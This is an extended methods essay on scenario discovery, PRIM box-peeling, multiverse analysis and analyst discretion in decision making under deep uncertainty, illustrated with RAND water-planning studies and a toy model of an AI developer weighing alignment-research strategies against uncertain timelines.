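The developer can use its runs to answer this for average cost. Suppose that timelines are spread evenly within each decade and *D* is still spread evenly from 0 to 20. If the timeline is under ten years, the steady strategy costs 22.5 units on average and the intensive one 20. If it is over ten years, they cost 7.5 and 15. The intensive strategy therefore has the lower average cost only if the chance of a timeline under ten years is above 75 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 40 and 60 percent would both choose the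 steady strategy on this basis, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about timelines. Two who put it at 60 and 90 percent would choose different strategies, so they do need to resolve theirs.

The comparison may also suggest a strategy that nobody had proposed. Intensive work has a higher average cost partly because the developer pays for all *T* years even when the work finishes early. Suppose the developer works at double pace but stops paying once alignment is done. This revised strategy fails in the same 25 percent of futures, but its average cost falls to about 11.7 units and its largest regret to 10. It beats both original strategies on average cost and largest regret and matches the better of them on failures, so the developer no longer has to settle which score to use.

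The revision works only if the developer can tell when alignment is finished. That is doubtful, because researchers have a limited understanding of what goals AI systems acquire. A developer that can't tell has only the original two strategies, and the original disagreement remains. As with the verification of a pause, the ensemble would not reveal this problem, because the model is built on the assumption that the developer can tell.

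RAND used the same process to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water agency, test its 2005 plan in 200 futures with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Failures fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if the gap grew too large.

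The agency also chose to add more water recycling and storage, which cut the number of failures to 25. Adopting every proposed enhancement would have removed almost all the failures, but it was harder to implement. RAND lacked good cost data, so it ranked the plans by difficulty, and the final trade-off compared a precise count of failures with a rough judgment of effort.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

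The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven American states that share the river began studying whether it could meet their needs over the next 50 years. RAND helped them design the analysis, and they finished the study in 2012.

The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions to make 23,508 futures. Lempert (2016), who rounds this to 24,000, notes that the study used the client's existing simulation model and 26 measures of performance, covering water supply, energy, recreation, the environment and the economy. The states already knew this model, so the analysts avoided an argument about a new one.

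The researchers first simulated the river's current management in each future and found that it missed its delivery goals in many of them. They then tested four portfolios of investments. One focused on reliable supply and another on environmental performance. The third included every option in either of those two, and the fourth included only the options in both. Each portfolio was adaptive, with a simulated manager who checked reservoir levels and recent flows every year and added the next investment on the list when they fell below set thresholds.

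None of the four portfolios was best on every measure. In futures with declining supply, the reliability portfolio and the all-inclusive one left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective across futures. Ocean desalination and some other options were better suited to futures that called for more investment. In many of the driest futures, none of the portfolios was enough.

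This gave the states a list of things to do first without requiring them to agree on a climate forecast, but they still disagreed over who should use less water. The current operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire in 2026. To develop new ones, the Bureau of Reclamation tested each alternative in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. It trained the states, tribes and other interested parties in the method and gave them an online tool for testing their own proposals. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental review published in July, compares taking no action with five other alternatives and reports that the states had still not reached a long-term agreement. The federal government therefore proposed a ten-year framework that could accommodate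 such an agreement. According to the review, even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

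## How scenario discovery finds the futures in which a strategy fails

Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to search the ensemble for a few simple conditions that describe most of the failing futures and few of the others. The steady safety strategy fails in 50 percent of its ensemble, but the AI developer can't tell from that figure whether to worry about short timelines, hard alignment or some combination of the two. Managers on the Colorado River, by contrast, know that critically dry futures worry them most, and they can watch for signs of them.

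Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the 2000s. Analysts usually run it with PRIM, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 as a general tool for finding regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. Some of PRIM's difficulties arise because they did not design it for planning.

### Peeling a box

PRIM produces boxes. A box is a set of limits on the parameters, such as *T* ≤ 12 and *D* ≥ 8, and with two parameters it is a rectangle on a chart. Two measures show how well a box fits the failures:

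coverage = failing futures inside the box ÷ all failing futures

density = failing futures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

A box with high coverage misses few failures, and a box with high density contains few successes. The search for a good box has five steps:

1. The analyst marks each future as a failure or a success.
2. The computer starts with a box that holds every future. Its coverage is 100 percent and its density is the strategy's failure rate.
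3. For each parameter, the computer tests two cuts, one removing the futures with the highest values and one removing those with the lowest. Each slice is thin, commonly 5 or 10 percent of the futures still in the box.
4. The computer makes whichever cut leaves the highest density, then tests the smaller box in the same way. It stops when the box is down to a minimum number of futures, which the analyst has set.
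5. The computer tries pasting thin slices back onto each side, in case an earlier cut removed too much, and keeps any that improve the box.

Many analysts skip the last step, pasting. *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021), a study of how to get better boxes from fewer runs, found that pasting had a negligible effect in its experiments. The small cuts matter more, and they are why the method is called patient. A bad early cut removes only a few futures, leaving enough for later cuts to make up for it.

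The steady strategy fails wherever *D* is greater than *T*, and its opening density is 50 percent. Suppose each cut removes 5 percent of the futures. Cutting off the longest timelines, from 19 to 20 years, removes a slice in which only 2.5 percent of futures fail, so the density of the rest rises to 52.5 percent. Cutting off the easiest alignment, where *D* is under one year, has the same effect. The other two cuts would remove mostly failures and lower the density to 47.5 percent. The computer therefore makes one of the first two cuts, and since they are tied, chance differences in the sample determine which.

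In a very large sample the cuts then alternate between the top of *T* and the bottom of *D*, and the box shrinks towards the corner with short timelines and hard alignment. The computer records every box on the way, which gives the analyst a sequence to choose from:

| Box | Cuts needed, roughly | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| *T* ≤ 15, *D* ≥ 5 | 11 | 77.8% | 87.5% |
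| *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 | 20 | 94.4% | 68% |
| *T* ≤ 10, *D* ≥ 10 | 27 | 100% | 50% |

The percentages are ratios of areas. The box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 is a square 12 years on each side, with an area of 144. The successes inside it form a triangle with two sides of four years and an area of 8, leaving 136 for the failures. The density is therefore 136/144. Failures occupy an area of 200 in the whole ensemble, so the coverage is 136/200.

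### Choosing among the boxes

None of these boxes is exact, because the boundary between failure and success is the diagonal line where *D* equals *T*, and a box has only vertical and horizontal sides. A larger box includes successes near the diagonal, and a smaller one leaves out failures. For example, the steady strategy fails in the planning team's short-timeline future, where *T* = 5 and *D* = 8, but that future lies outside the purest box, which starts at ten years of alignment work. A developer who remembered only "timelines under ten years and alignment work over ten" would miss the future that first worried the team.

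The analyst can get a closer fit with several boxes, by removing the futures inside the first box and running PRIM again on the rest. Starting from *T* ≤ 10, *D* ≥ 10, adding two boxes of five years by five raises the coverage to 75 percent with no loss of density, and adding four more, smaller still, raises it to 87.5 percent. But the developer then has seven boxes to remember instead of one, and their combined staircase shape is harder to explain to officials.

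The third criterion is simplicity. Analysts usually measure it by counting the boxes and the parameters those boxes restrict, although nobody has a satisfactory measure of how easily a reader understands a description. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, notes that coverage, density and simplicity generally trade off against one another and that there is no all-purpose formula for combining them. His software therefore displays many boxes and helps the user choose among them.

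PRIM optimizes only for density. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that this leaves coverage and simplicity to be dealt with afterwards, and proposes searching for all three at once. This search may find boxes that PRIM misses, but it also produces a set of boxes, each better than the others in some respect, so someone still has to choose among them.

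Once chosen, a box is useful for comparing strategies. The intensive strategy fails only where *D* is greater than 2*T*. The box *T* ≤ 6, *D* ≥ 8 describes its failures with 94.4 percent density and 68 percent coverage, the same figures as the box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 has for the steady strategy. Doubling the pace of work therefore lowers the box's upper limit on timelines from 12 years to six. An official can debate whether that change is worth the money more easily than whether a 25 percent failure rate is acceptable.

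### The renewable energy study

In the 2010 study that became the standard example of scenario discovery, Bryant and Lempert examined a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when it would become unacceptably expensive. Their study had nine parameters, so they could not simply plot the failures on a chart and see the pattern, as they could have with two.

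*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes how Bryant and Lempert used Latin hypercube sampling to vary nine quantities in an existing simulation model. For example, the cost of producing biofuel ranged from 67 to 134 dollars per unit, and the supply of cheap biomass from 450 to 1,000 million tons. Other quantities described how strongly oil supply and transport demand respond to price. The dataset contains 882 futures.

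*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used software package EMA Workbench, reruns PRIM on the same data with 10 percent slices. The proposal was too expensive in 89 of the 882 futures, so density started at about 10 percent. By the last box, density had risen to 100 percent and coverage had fallen to 51 percent. That box restricts six of the nine quantities and holds about 45 futures.

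The strategy fails in every future in this box, but the box leaves out almost half the failures and takes six conditions to describe. The scenario planner Peter Schwartz advised using no more than three or four scenarios, each built around two or three uncertainties. An analyst who followed that advice would stop earlier in the sequence and accept a box that includes some successes.

Some of the six conditions may also be accidents of the sample. With nine parameters and two ends to each, the computer tests 18 cuts at every step and keeps the one that looks best, so it can pick a parameter that has no real effect. Bryant's software offers two checks. A reproducibility test reruns PRIM on different subsets of the futures to see whether it picks the same parameters each time. A "quasi-significance" test estimates how likely a limit on a parameter would be to raise density as much as it did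 if that parameter had no effect. This second test tends to overstate the significance of the limits, because PRIM has already searched the same futures for the ones that look best.

### Trees and rotated boxes

The main alternative to PRIM is classification and regression trees (CART), which splits the whole ensemble in two at the point that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part the same way. For the steady strategy, the first split falls at ten years on either *T* or *D*, and leaves 75 percent failures on one side and 25 percent on the other. Further splits approximate the diagonal in steps. Because CART can halve the data at each split, while PRIM removes only a little at a time, CART has fewer chances to recover from a poor split.

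Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared PRIM and CART in 2008. They used artificial data in which the failures filled simple barrel-like shapes, some of them intersecting, in three and in ten dimensions. Because they knew where the failures were, they could see each method's mistakes. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's summary, Lempert and his colleagues judged neither method superior. PRIM sometimes restricted too many parameters, and it could merge two separate groups of failures into one box, though the analyst could correct some of its faults. CART ran without supervision but could produce too many boxes to interpret, some of them lopsided.

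Both methods describe slanted boundaries poorly. Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by rotating the data before running PRIM. In the steady strategy's case, a 45-degree rotation would align the diagonal with a side of the box, and the single condition *D* − *T* > 0 would have 100 percent density and 100 percent coverage. It would also be easy to explain, as "alignment takes longer than we have". Rotation works well here because both quantities are in years. A rotated box for the renewable energy study might limit some weighted sum of biofuel costs, biomass supply and the response of oil producers to price, which would be hard to interpret. Rotation also handles categories badly, since there is no sensible way to rotate "treaty" and "no treaty".

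ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, tested whether a newer tree method with slanted cuts, HHCART(D), could do better. They generated 10,000 points for each of two shapes, a tilted rectangle and a barbell made of two discs joined by a bar. They blurred the edges, because failures in real models rarely have clean borders.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
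|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted method should have suited the rectangle, but it did not find the four slanted lines that describe that shape exactly, because it makes one cut at a time from a short list of directions without accounting for how the cuts will fit together. On the barbell it needed four slanted conditions, each a weighted sum of the two inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still appears to be the method of choice, mainly because its results are simple.

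Two shapes in two dimensions are weak evidence for a general ranking. No method in the table is best on both coverage and density, so the conclusion also depends on how much one values simplicity. The researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand from the peeling sequence and tuned the trees to avoid fragmented results, so the table compares the algorithms as skilled people use them. This reflects practice but doesn't show how the algorithms would perform unaided.

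### What the analyst still decides

A good argument for scenario discovery over hand-picked sets is that it explores consequences before simplifying. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that scenario writers usually reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few drivers before they explore any consequences, and can lose interesting combinations as a result. For example, the Centre for Future Generations dropped sudden take-off from its parameters before anyone had tested a policy against it. With an ensemble, the Centre could have kept take-off speed as a parameter until the results showed whether it mattered.

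The analyst decides what counts as a failure before PRIM starts. The model produces a result for every future, the analyst's failure threshold sorts the results into two groups, and PRIM only describes the group of failures. The analyst also sets the size of the slices and the rule for choosing cuts, and then picks the final box. PRIM does constrain the analyst, because anyone with the same runs and settings can reproduce the same sequence of boxes, which isn't possible when a writer picks scenarios because they seem interesting.

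The threshold for failure can change the conclusion. So far the steady strategy has counted as failing whenever alignment was unfinished at the deadline. A developer could reasonably object that this blames the strategy for futures in which nothing would have worked, and count as failures only those where its regret is above 10 units. These are the futures in which only the intensive strategy succeeds, with *D* between *T* and 2*T*, and they make up 25 percent of the ensemble.

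Under this definition, the box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 is a poor description, as its density drops from 94.4 to 36.1 percent and its coverage from 68 to 52 percent. A box with *T* between 8 and 14 and *D* ≥ 10 does much better, with 80 percent density and 48 percent coverage. The developer would now conclude that the danger lies in medium timelines, because the choice between these two strategies hardly matters when timelines are very short. Both definitions are defensible, and both were applied to the same model and futures.

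There is no agreed slice size, and some software uses 5 percent by default while some uses 10. For the steady strategy the choice is harmless. The only drawback of 10 percent slices is that they offer fewer boxes along the way, because they reach the corner in about 13 cuts instead of 27. With more parameters, the choice matters a good deal. Arzamasov and Böhm ran PRIM on 33 test problems, mostly mathematical functions with known properties, and drew 50 samples for each. With 400 runs and 5 percent slices, the purest box restricted an average of 7.8 parameters, 2.8 of which had no effect on the result. When they tuned the slice size to each sample, the box restricted an average of 4.3 parameters, 0.3 of which had no effect.

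An analyst using the untuned version could easily tell a client to monitor an irrelevant parameter. More data would not have helped much, because the average number of irrelevant parameters was still 2.4 with 800 runs. However, these figures describe the last and purest box in each sequence, where the problem is likely to be worst. An analyst who stopped at an earlier box would probably restrict fewer parameters.

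The rule for choosing cuts, which specialists call the objective function, matters when parameters are of different kinds. Suppose the current box holds *n* futures with density *d*, and a cut would leave *n*′ futures with density *d*′. Friedman and Fisher suggested three rules:

- Make the cut with the highest *d*′.
- Make the cut with the highest (*d*′ − *d*) ÷ (*n* − *n*′), the gain in density for each future removed.
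- Make the cut with the highest *n*′ × (*d*′ − *d*) ÷ (*n* − *n*′), which also favours cuts that leave more futures in the box.

If every slice holds the same number of futures, all three rules pick the same cut. Categories are an exception, because the computer can only remove all the futures in a category or none. A model of AI strategy might combine a timeline in years with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treaty exists. Removing every future with a treaty could discard half the ensemble in one cut, and the first rule doesn't account for that loss.

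Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the rules on three published cases. On the renewable energy data, where all nine quantities are continuous, the first two rules gave the same boxes until density reached 100 percent. Differences were minor in the second case, which had 286 futures. The third case was a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain factors of mixed types, run 20,000 times. The first rule kept cutting whole categories in this case, and the other two gave boxes with better coverage and density. The second rule is now the default in the most widely used package, so many analysts use it without having chosen it.

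Picking the final box is the most visible of these decisions, though not always the most important. The three boxes for the steady strategy miss different numbers of failures, but they all describe futures with short timelines and hard alignment. The choice of box affects which futures people discuss, and therefore how they revise the strategy, but it doesn't change the strategies' scores. Changing the failure threshold affects the scores as well as the discussion and revisions.

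### How much the boxes move between samples

Even with all these settings fixed in advance, a different sample can produce a different box. In the four-future grid used earlier, for example, the steady strategy fails in the two futures where *D* is above 10 and succeeds in the other two. The single condition *D* ≥ 10 therefore has perfect density and coverage, and the timeline looks irrelevant. In a very large ensemble, the same condition scores only 75 percent on both measures, because failure also depends on the timeline.

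Arzamasov and Böhm measured the effect on their 33 test problems. They drew repeated samples from the same model, ran PRIM on each, and scored pairs of the resulting boxes by dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover, so identical boxes score 100 percent. With 5 percent slices, the average score was about 41 percent for samples of 200 runs, 43 percent for 400 and 45 percent for 800. Two boxes of equal size that score 43 percent have about 60 percent of their volume in common, so a typical pair covers the same general area but has different limits. On one problem with 20 parameters, the score was only 15 percent even with 800 runs.

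Results were no better on the renewable energy data. Arzamasov and Böhm repeatedly held back a fifth of the 882 futures and ran PRIM on the rest. Any two of these samples shared most of their futures, but the boxes still scored only 41 percent on average, even with the slice size tuned. About 84 percent of the held-back futures inside the purest boxes were failures. That is far above the initial 10 percent, but the tutorial's 100 percent was measured on the same futures that PRIM had searched, so the share is likely to be lower in new ones.

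Some problems are much more stable. A lake pollution model with five uncertain inputs scored 75 percent, and a third of its futures counted as interesting. Either its smaller number of inputs or its larger share of interesting futures could explain why it scored higher than the renewable energy model. This gives a developer who wants reliable boxes a reason to keep an AI model small, although a small model may leave out something that matters.

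### Making the boxes more reliable

Quadrupling the number of runs from 200 to 800 raised the average overlap by less than five percentage points. Arzamasov and Böhm's method, REDS, increases the overlap more with the same runs. It trains a machine-learning model on the existing futures, uses it to predict failure or success in up to 100,000 new ones, and runs PRIM on the predictions. On the renewable energy data, this raised the overlap from 41 percent to between 61 and 67 percent, and the share of failures in held-back futures from 84 to about 94 percent. The boxes also restricted about one fewer parameter.

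These are the inventors' own tests, and the predictions come from a second model whose errors an analyst would also have to watch for. For a model that runs as quickly as the two-parameter example, it would be simpler to run the model itself 100,000 times. REDS is more useful when a single run takes hours. It can also make a box more stable without making it more relevant, because it learns from whatever failure threshold the analyst has set.

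Resampling is a less demanding remedy, and analysts use it in two ways. They can run PRIM on many random resamples of the futures and keep the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. In Arzamasov and Böhm's tests with 400 runs, this raised the overlap only from 42.7 to 43.2 percent. Analysts can also use Bryant's reproducibility test, which leaves the boxes unchanged but shows how far to trust them. If biofuel costs appear in nearly every rerun and oil supply in a third of them, the analyst can report biofuel costs with confidence and drop oil supply.

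Analysts should also score their boxes on futures that PRIM has not seen. When Arzamasov and Böhm did this with a different box-finding algorithm, they found that scores from the original data were too high and put two versions of the algorithm in the wrong order. They list Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's comparison among the studies that lacked this check and used only a few datasets. This somewhat weakens the case for the newer cutting rules, though their advantage in the mixed-type case came from 20,000 runs, where chance plays a smaller part.

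Analysts can also check their results by running more than one algorithm. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen sorted 286 runs of a world economy model into five kinds of outcome and described each kind with CART and two versions of PRIM. CART produced the same box as one version of PRIM for one kind of outcome and the same box as the other version for another. But one version of PRIM found no good description of a kind of outcome that the other two methods captured well. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen suggest using all three methods and combining the results, since the choice among them depends partly on the analyst's preferences.

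The simplest remedy is to report several boxes from the sequence. The developer could publish *T* ≤ 10, *D* ≥ 10 as the core of the danger zone and *T* ≤ 15, *D* ≥ 5 as its outer edge. The steady strategy fails in every future inside the core, in 60 percent of those between the core and the outer edge, and in about 14 percent of those beyond it. The planning team's short-timeline future lies between the core and the outer edge, so readers would see it reported as a serious risk rather than left out.

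## What it would mean to reduce the analyst's discretion

An analyst who builds an ensemble makes decisions that a scenario writer never faces, such as how many futures to run and how much data PRIM should remove at each step. If discretion means room to make defensible choices that change the result, the computed method seems to increase it. People who claim that the method reduces discretion usually mean something other than the number of choices, and nobody can test their claim until they explain what they mean.

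### Four meanings of less discretion

Most simply, reducing the analyst's discretion means leaving the analyst fewer choices to make. The Centre for Future Generations wrote four rules to exclude some of its 512 combinations, then chose which of the rest to write stories about. If its staff could have tested a policy against all 512, they would not have needed either step.

An analyst may instead have just as many choices, but they affect the verdict less. In the British capacity recommendation, for example, the two extreme scenarios out of 19 determined the answer, so decisions about the other 17 had no effect on it.

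Analysts can also make their discretion easier to challenge by letting other people see and change their choices. The Centre published its reasons for dropping combinations, so a reader can discover that no future in the set has both powerful open-weight models and little misuse, and can write one that does. Publishing the reasons did not reduce the number of choices the staff made or change the effect of each one.

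Finally, the analyst may have to choose scenarios before seeing the results. The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios before departments tested their plans against them, so its officials could not favour futures that made a particular plan look good.

A method can do better on one of these and worse on another. An ensemble adds technical choices, but most of them end up as settings in a program. Another analyst can read those settings, change them and run the program again, which isn't possible with a writer's sense that a story is interesting.

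RDM does worse than the Government Office's procedure on timing, by design. When a strategy survives every future tested so far, analysts look for harsher ones, and Bankes suggests both searching by computer and asking people to imagine conditions that would defeat the strategy. Analysts therefore choose later futures based on earlier results. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the share of futures in which a strategy fails hard to interpret, because an analyst who disliked the strategy could search harder for failures.

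### How far analysts' choices move results

Researchers in statistics and psychology have measured this kind of discretion. Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, to use the same dataset to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) reports the teams' estimates as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

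The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors an analyst adjusts for. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread in results. A planning body therefore can't expect to remove discretion by hiring more skilled or more neutral people. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so a policymaker who needed only the direction of the effect could have relied on a single team more safely than one who needed its size.

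The experiment shows how much results vary, but it is less useful for tracing the variation to particular choices. Multiverse analysis traces it by having one team run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied the method to a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed the alternatives, drawing where possible on the same researchers' other papers. For the first of two studies, this gave 180 combinations. They then removed the inconsistent ones, much as scenario writers do in morphological analysis, which left 120.

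The published effect was statistically significant in only seven of the 120 combinations. In the second study it was significant in 88 of 210, and the analysis showed that the result depended heavily on the definitions of fertility and relationship status but hardly at all on the rules for excluding participants. Much of the trouble came from a single questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the 120 combinations to 40. Better measurement would have left the analyst with fewer choices, which no method of analysis could have done. Alignment difficulty, which has no agreed unit, presents the same problem on a larger scale.

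Many scientists try to limit discretion by preregistering a study, which means committing to the analysis before collecting the data. But choices made before collecting the data can affect the result as much as those made afterward. Steegen et al. point out that the researcher still reports only one combination of choices, so readers can't see whether another would have reversed the result.

The AI developer can run a small multiverse of its own. Suppose *T* and *D* again range evenly from 0 to 20 years. The developer is unsure which of three scores to use, and whether failure should cost 15, 30 or 60 units. The better strategy in each case is:

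| Score | Failure costs 15 | Failure costs 30 | Failure costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures failed | Intensive | Intensive | Intensive |
| Largest regret | Steady | Intensive | Intensive |
| Average cost | Steady | Steady | Intensive |

The intensive strategy wins in six cases out of nine. If the developer counts failures, it doesn't need to agree on what a failure costs, because the same strategy wins in every column. If it prefers average cost, the winner depends on the cost assigned to a failure. The tally of six out of nine is not the probability that the intensive strategy is right, because it depends on which cases are included. If a colleague adds a column in which failure costs 10 units, the steady strategy wins two of the three new cases, and the intensive strategy's tally becomes seven out of twelve.

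Whoever lists the options can therefore influence a multiverse, as with the futures in a set of scenarios. Steegen et al. accept that judging which options are reasonable is subjective. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) add that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory, which makes it hard to rule any of them out. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that analysts can selectively add or omit options, and proposes collecting options from many researchers instead.

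An ordinary ensemble varies conditions in the world, such as timelines, but usually holds the analyst's decisions fixed. Ten thousand futures that share one model, one score and one penalty for failure fill only one cell of the table. Bankes recommends also varying the models and the measures of success, which would fill more cells.

### The argument in premises

The case for ensembles can now be set out in steps:

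1. The verdict from a small, hand-picked set depends on which futures are in it.
2. Choosing parameter ranges gives an analyst less power over the verdict than choosing futures does.
3. The algorithm, not the analyst, locates the futures in which a strategy fails.
4. Nobody shaped the model to give the verdict.

Therefore, ensembles reduce the analyst's discretion.

Premise 1 is about the effect of choices. If it were false, ensembles would have little to improve, but its truth alone is not a reason to favour them. It holds in the invented example, where a third future reversed the recommendation, and it fails wherever one strategy beats its rivals in every plausible future. A version of the red-card experiment could test it in practice by having several teams independently write scenarios for the same AI policy question. If their different sets kept producing the same recommendation, the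 premise would be false for that question.

The comparison between ranges and futures in premise 2 is also about their effect on verdicts. If defensible changes to the ranges reversed verdicts as often as defensible changes to a written set of scenarios, the premise would be false. We learn little from the number of choices. Ranges for nine quantities require 18 numbers, and three written scenarios covering the same nine require 27, but one of those 18 numbers could matter more than all the rest.

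Under premise 3, the analyst would make fewer choices, because they would no longer decide which failures to describe. They would also make some choices earlier if they had to define failure and set a rule for picking the box before seeing any runs. It would be evidence against the premise if two competent analysts started from the same runs and described the danger differently. The steady strategy is already an example, since one definition of failure put the danger in short timelines and another put it in medium ones. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, in which people define failure, the algorithm searches for failures, and people select from what it finds.

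Premise 4, which concerns timing, is easiest to believe when the model existed before the dispute, as the Colorado River model did. Records showing that modellers rewrote an equation after their preferred strategy lost would refute it. If a second model reversed the verdict over the same ranges, that would show that the choice of model had decided the matter, though it would not prove that anyone had shaped the first model. Bankes warns that staff who are asked for probabilities will bias their answers, consciously or not, to get the "correct" result. People can bias a model's equations for the same reason, even without intending to.

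Even if all four premises are true, they support only part of the conclusion. The first two would show that the analyst's choice of futures has less effect, and the third would show that the analyst has one fewer thing to choose. The fourth protects these gains, because a model built to favour one strategy could favour it whatever ranges the analyst picked. None concerns whether outsiders can see and change the analyst's choices, which is much closer to what RDM's developers promise.

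### What RDM's developers say about judgment

Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper, the standard example of scenario discovery, calls the method "participatory" and "computer-assisted" in its subtitle, and both terms imply that people stay in charge. Lempert (2017) also keeps people in charge in *Scenarios Emergent!*, a set of slides on the method. He lists bias and inconsistency among the faults of scenarios chosen by experts, and says that decision aids can often correct human biases. But the aids are meant to help scenarios "emerge from analysis, not be assembled as inputs to it", and people still choose among those that emerge.

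Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, describes society's decisions as laden with values and treats scientific evidence as an input to them. He recommends using several models instead of trusting one, and having experts, decision-makers and the public work out solutions together through "deliberation with analysis", in which the people responsible for a decision discuss their aims and options, analysts run the models, and the group then reconsiders both in light of the results. Lempert thinks that methods built on prediction can undermine trust when the future is deeply uncertain, but he also writes in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025) that unaided intuition will fail.

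On this view, analysts should make their judgments openly and let people argue about them. They are expected to change their minds after seeing the results, which a statistician would treat as a warning sign. The difference is reasonable up to a point. Redefining the outcome after seeing the data invalidates a significance test, which assumes that the outcome was fixed beforehand. An exploratory ensemble involves no such test, and a developer who redefines failure after seeing the runs may have learned what it cares about.

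A regulator who sees only the developer's final verdict can't tell whether the developer changed the definition because it had learned something or kept changing it until its favourite strategy won. A dated record of each change, with the verdict before and after it, would help the regulator judge without preventing the developer from learning.

### Whether complexity hides judgment

A sceptic could reply that computation hides judgment from the people who most need to see it. Anyone who can read five scenarios can object that something is missing, but fewer people can find a questionable range in a model's code, and the size of an ensemble can discourage them from looking. A minister who hears that a plan failed in 2,500 of 10,000 futures may not ask who decided that timelines stop at 20 years, even if the code shows that limit.

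Open code lets readers revisit some of the analyst's choices. The EMA Workbench tutorial displays the boxes from the renewable energy study on an interactive chart, where readers can inspect the limits of each one. The tutorial examines box 21, following Bryant and Lempert, but a reader who cares more about coverage can pick another. The input ranges are harder to question because the tutorial starts from finished runs. Even complete code would show only the choices that somebody programmed, so it would not reveal a possibility that nobody had thought of, such as a sudden take-off.

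Workshops can include people who don't read code, as the Bureau of Reclamation's training sessions did, and these people may notice what the modellers missed. But participants usually work within someone else's description of the problem. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, observe that parties to a dispute often disagree about what the problem is, and that tools designed around a single description serve them badly.

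Lempert and Turner therefore run the analysis separately for each contending worldview. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, welcomes this because it lets people stay loyal to their own communities while they look for a compromise. She considers that important, and perhaps essential, for a compromise to last. In the developer's case, staff who fear misaligned AI could define failure as unfinished alignment work, and staff who fear wasting money could define it as high regret. Each group would see where the steady strategy fails by that group's standard, without first having to accept the other's definition. The separate runs would take little effort with a two-parameter model. With a large model, each group would depend on specialists to turn its worldview into equations and would need a way to check that they had done so faithfully.

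## How much parameter ranges and sampling choices change the answer

Groups that define failure differently can still share one set of runs, and then they also share the limits on its parameters. In the running example, *T* and *D* each go from 0 to 20 years, and nobody has given a reason for stopping at 20. A colleague might object that AI could take 40 years to automate AI research. If the developer extends *T* to 40 and leaves *D* alone, a very large ensemble gives these scores:

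| Score | Steady, *T* 0–20 | Intensive, *T* 0–20 | Steady, *T* 0–40 | Intensive, *T* 0–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures failed | 50% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Largest regret | just under 30 | 20 | just under 30 | 40 |
| Average cost | 15 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 23.75 |

Both failure rates halve, although neither strategy has become safer. Alignment never takes more than 20 years in this ensemble, so both strategies succeed in every added future, and the original failures make up a smaller share of the total. An official who accepts a failure rate of up to 30 percent would reject the steady strategy under the first range and approve it under the second.

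The longer range also changes the minimax regret recommendation from intensive to steady work. The intensive strategy's largest regret equals the upper limit of *T*, while the steady strategy's largest regret occurs at very short timelines, which both ranges include. The recommendation changes once the upper limit passes 30 years.

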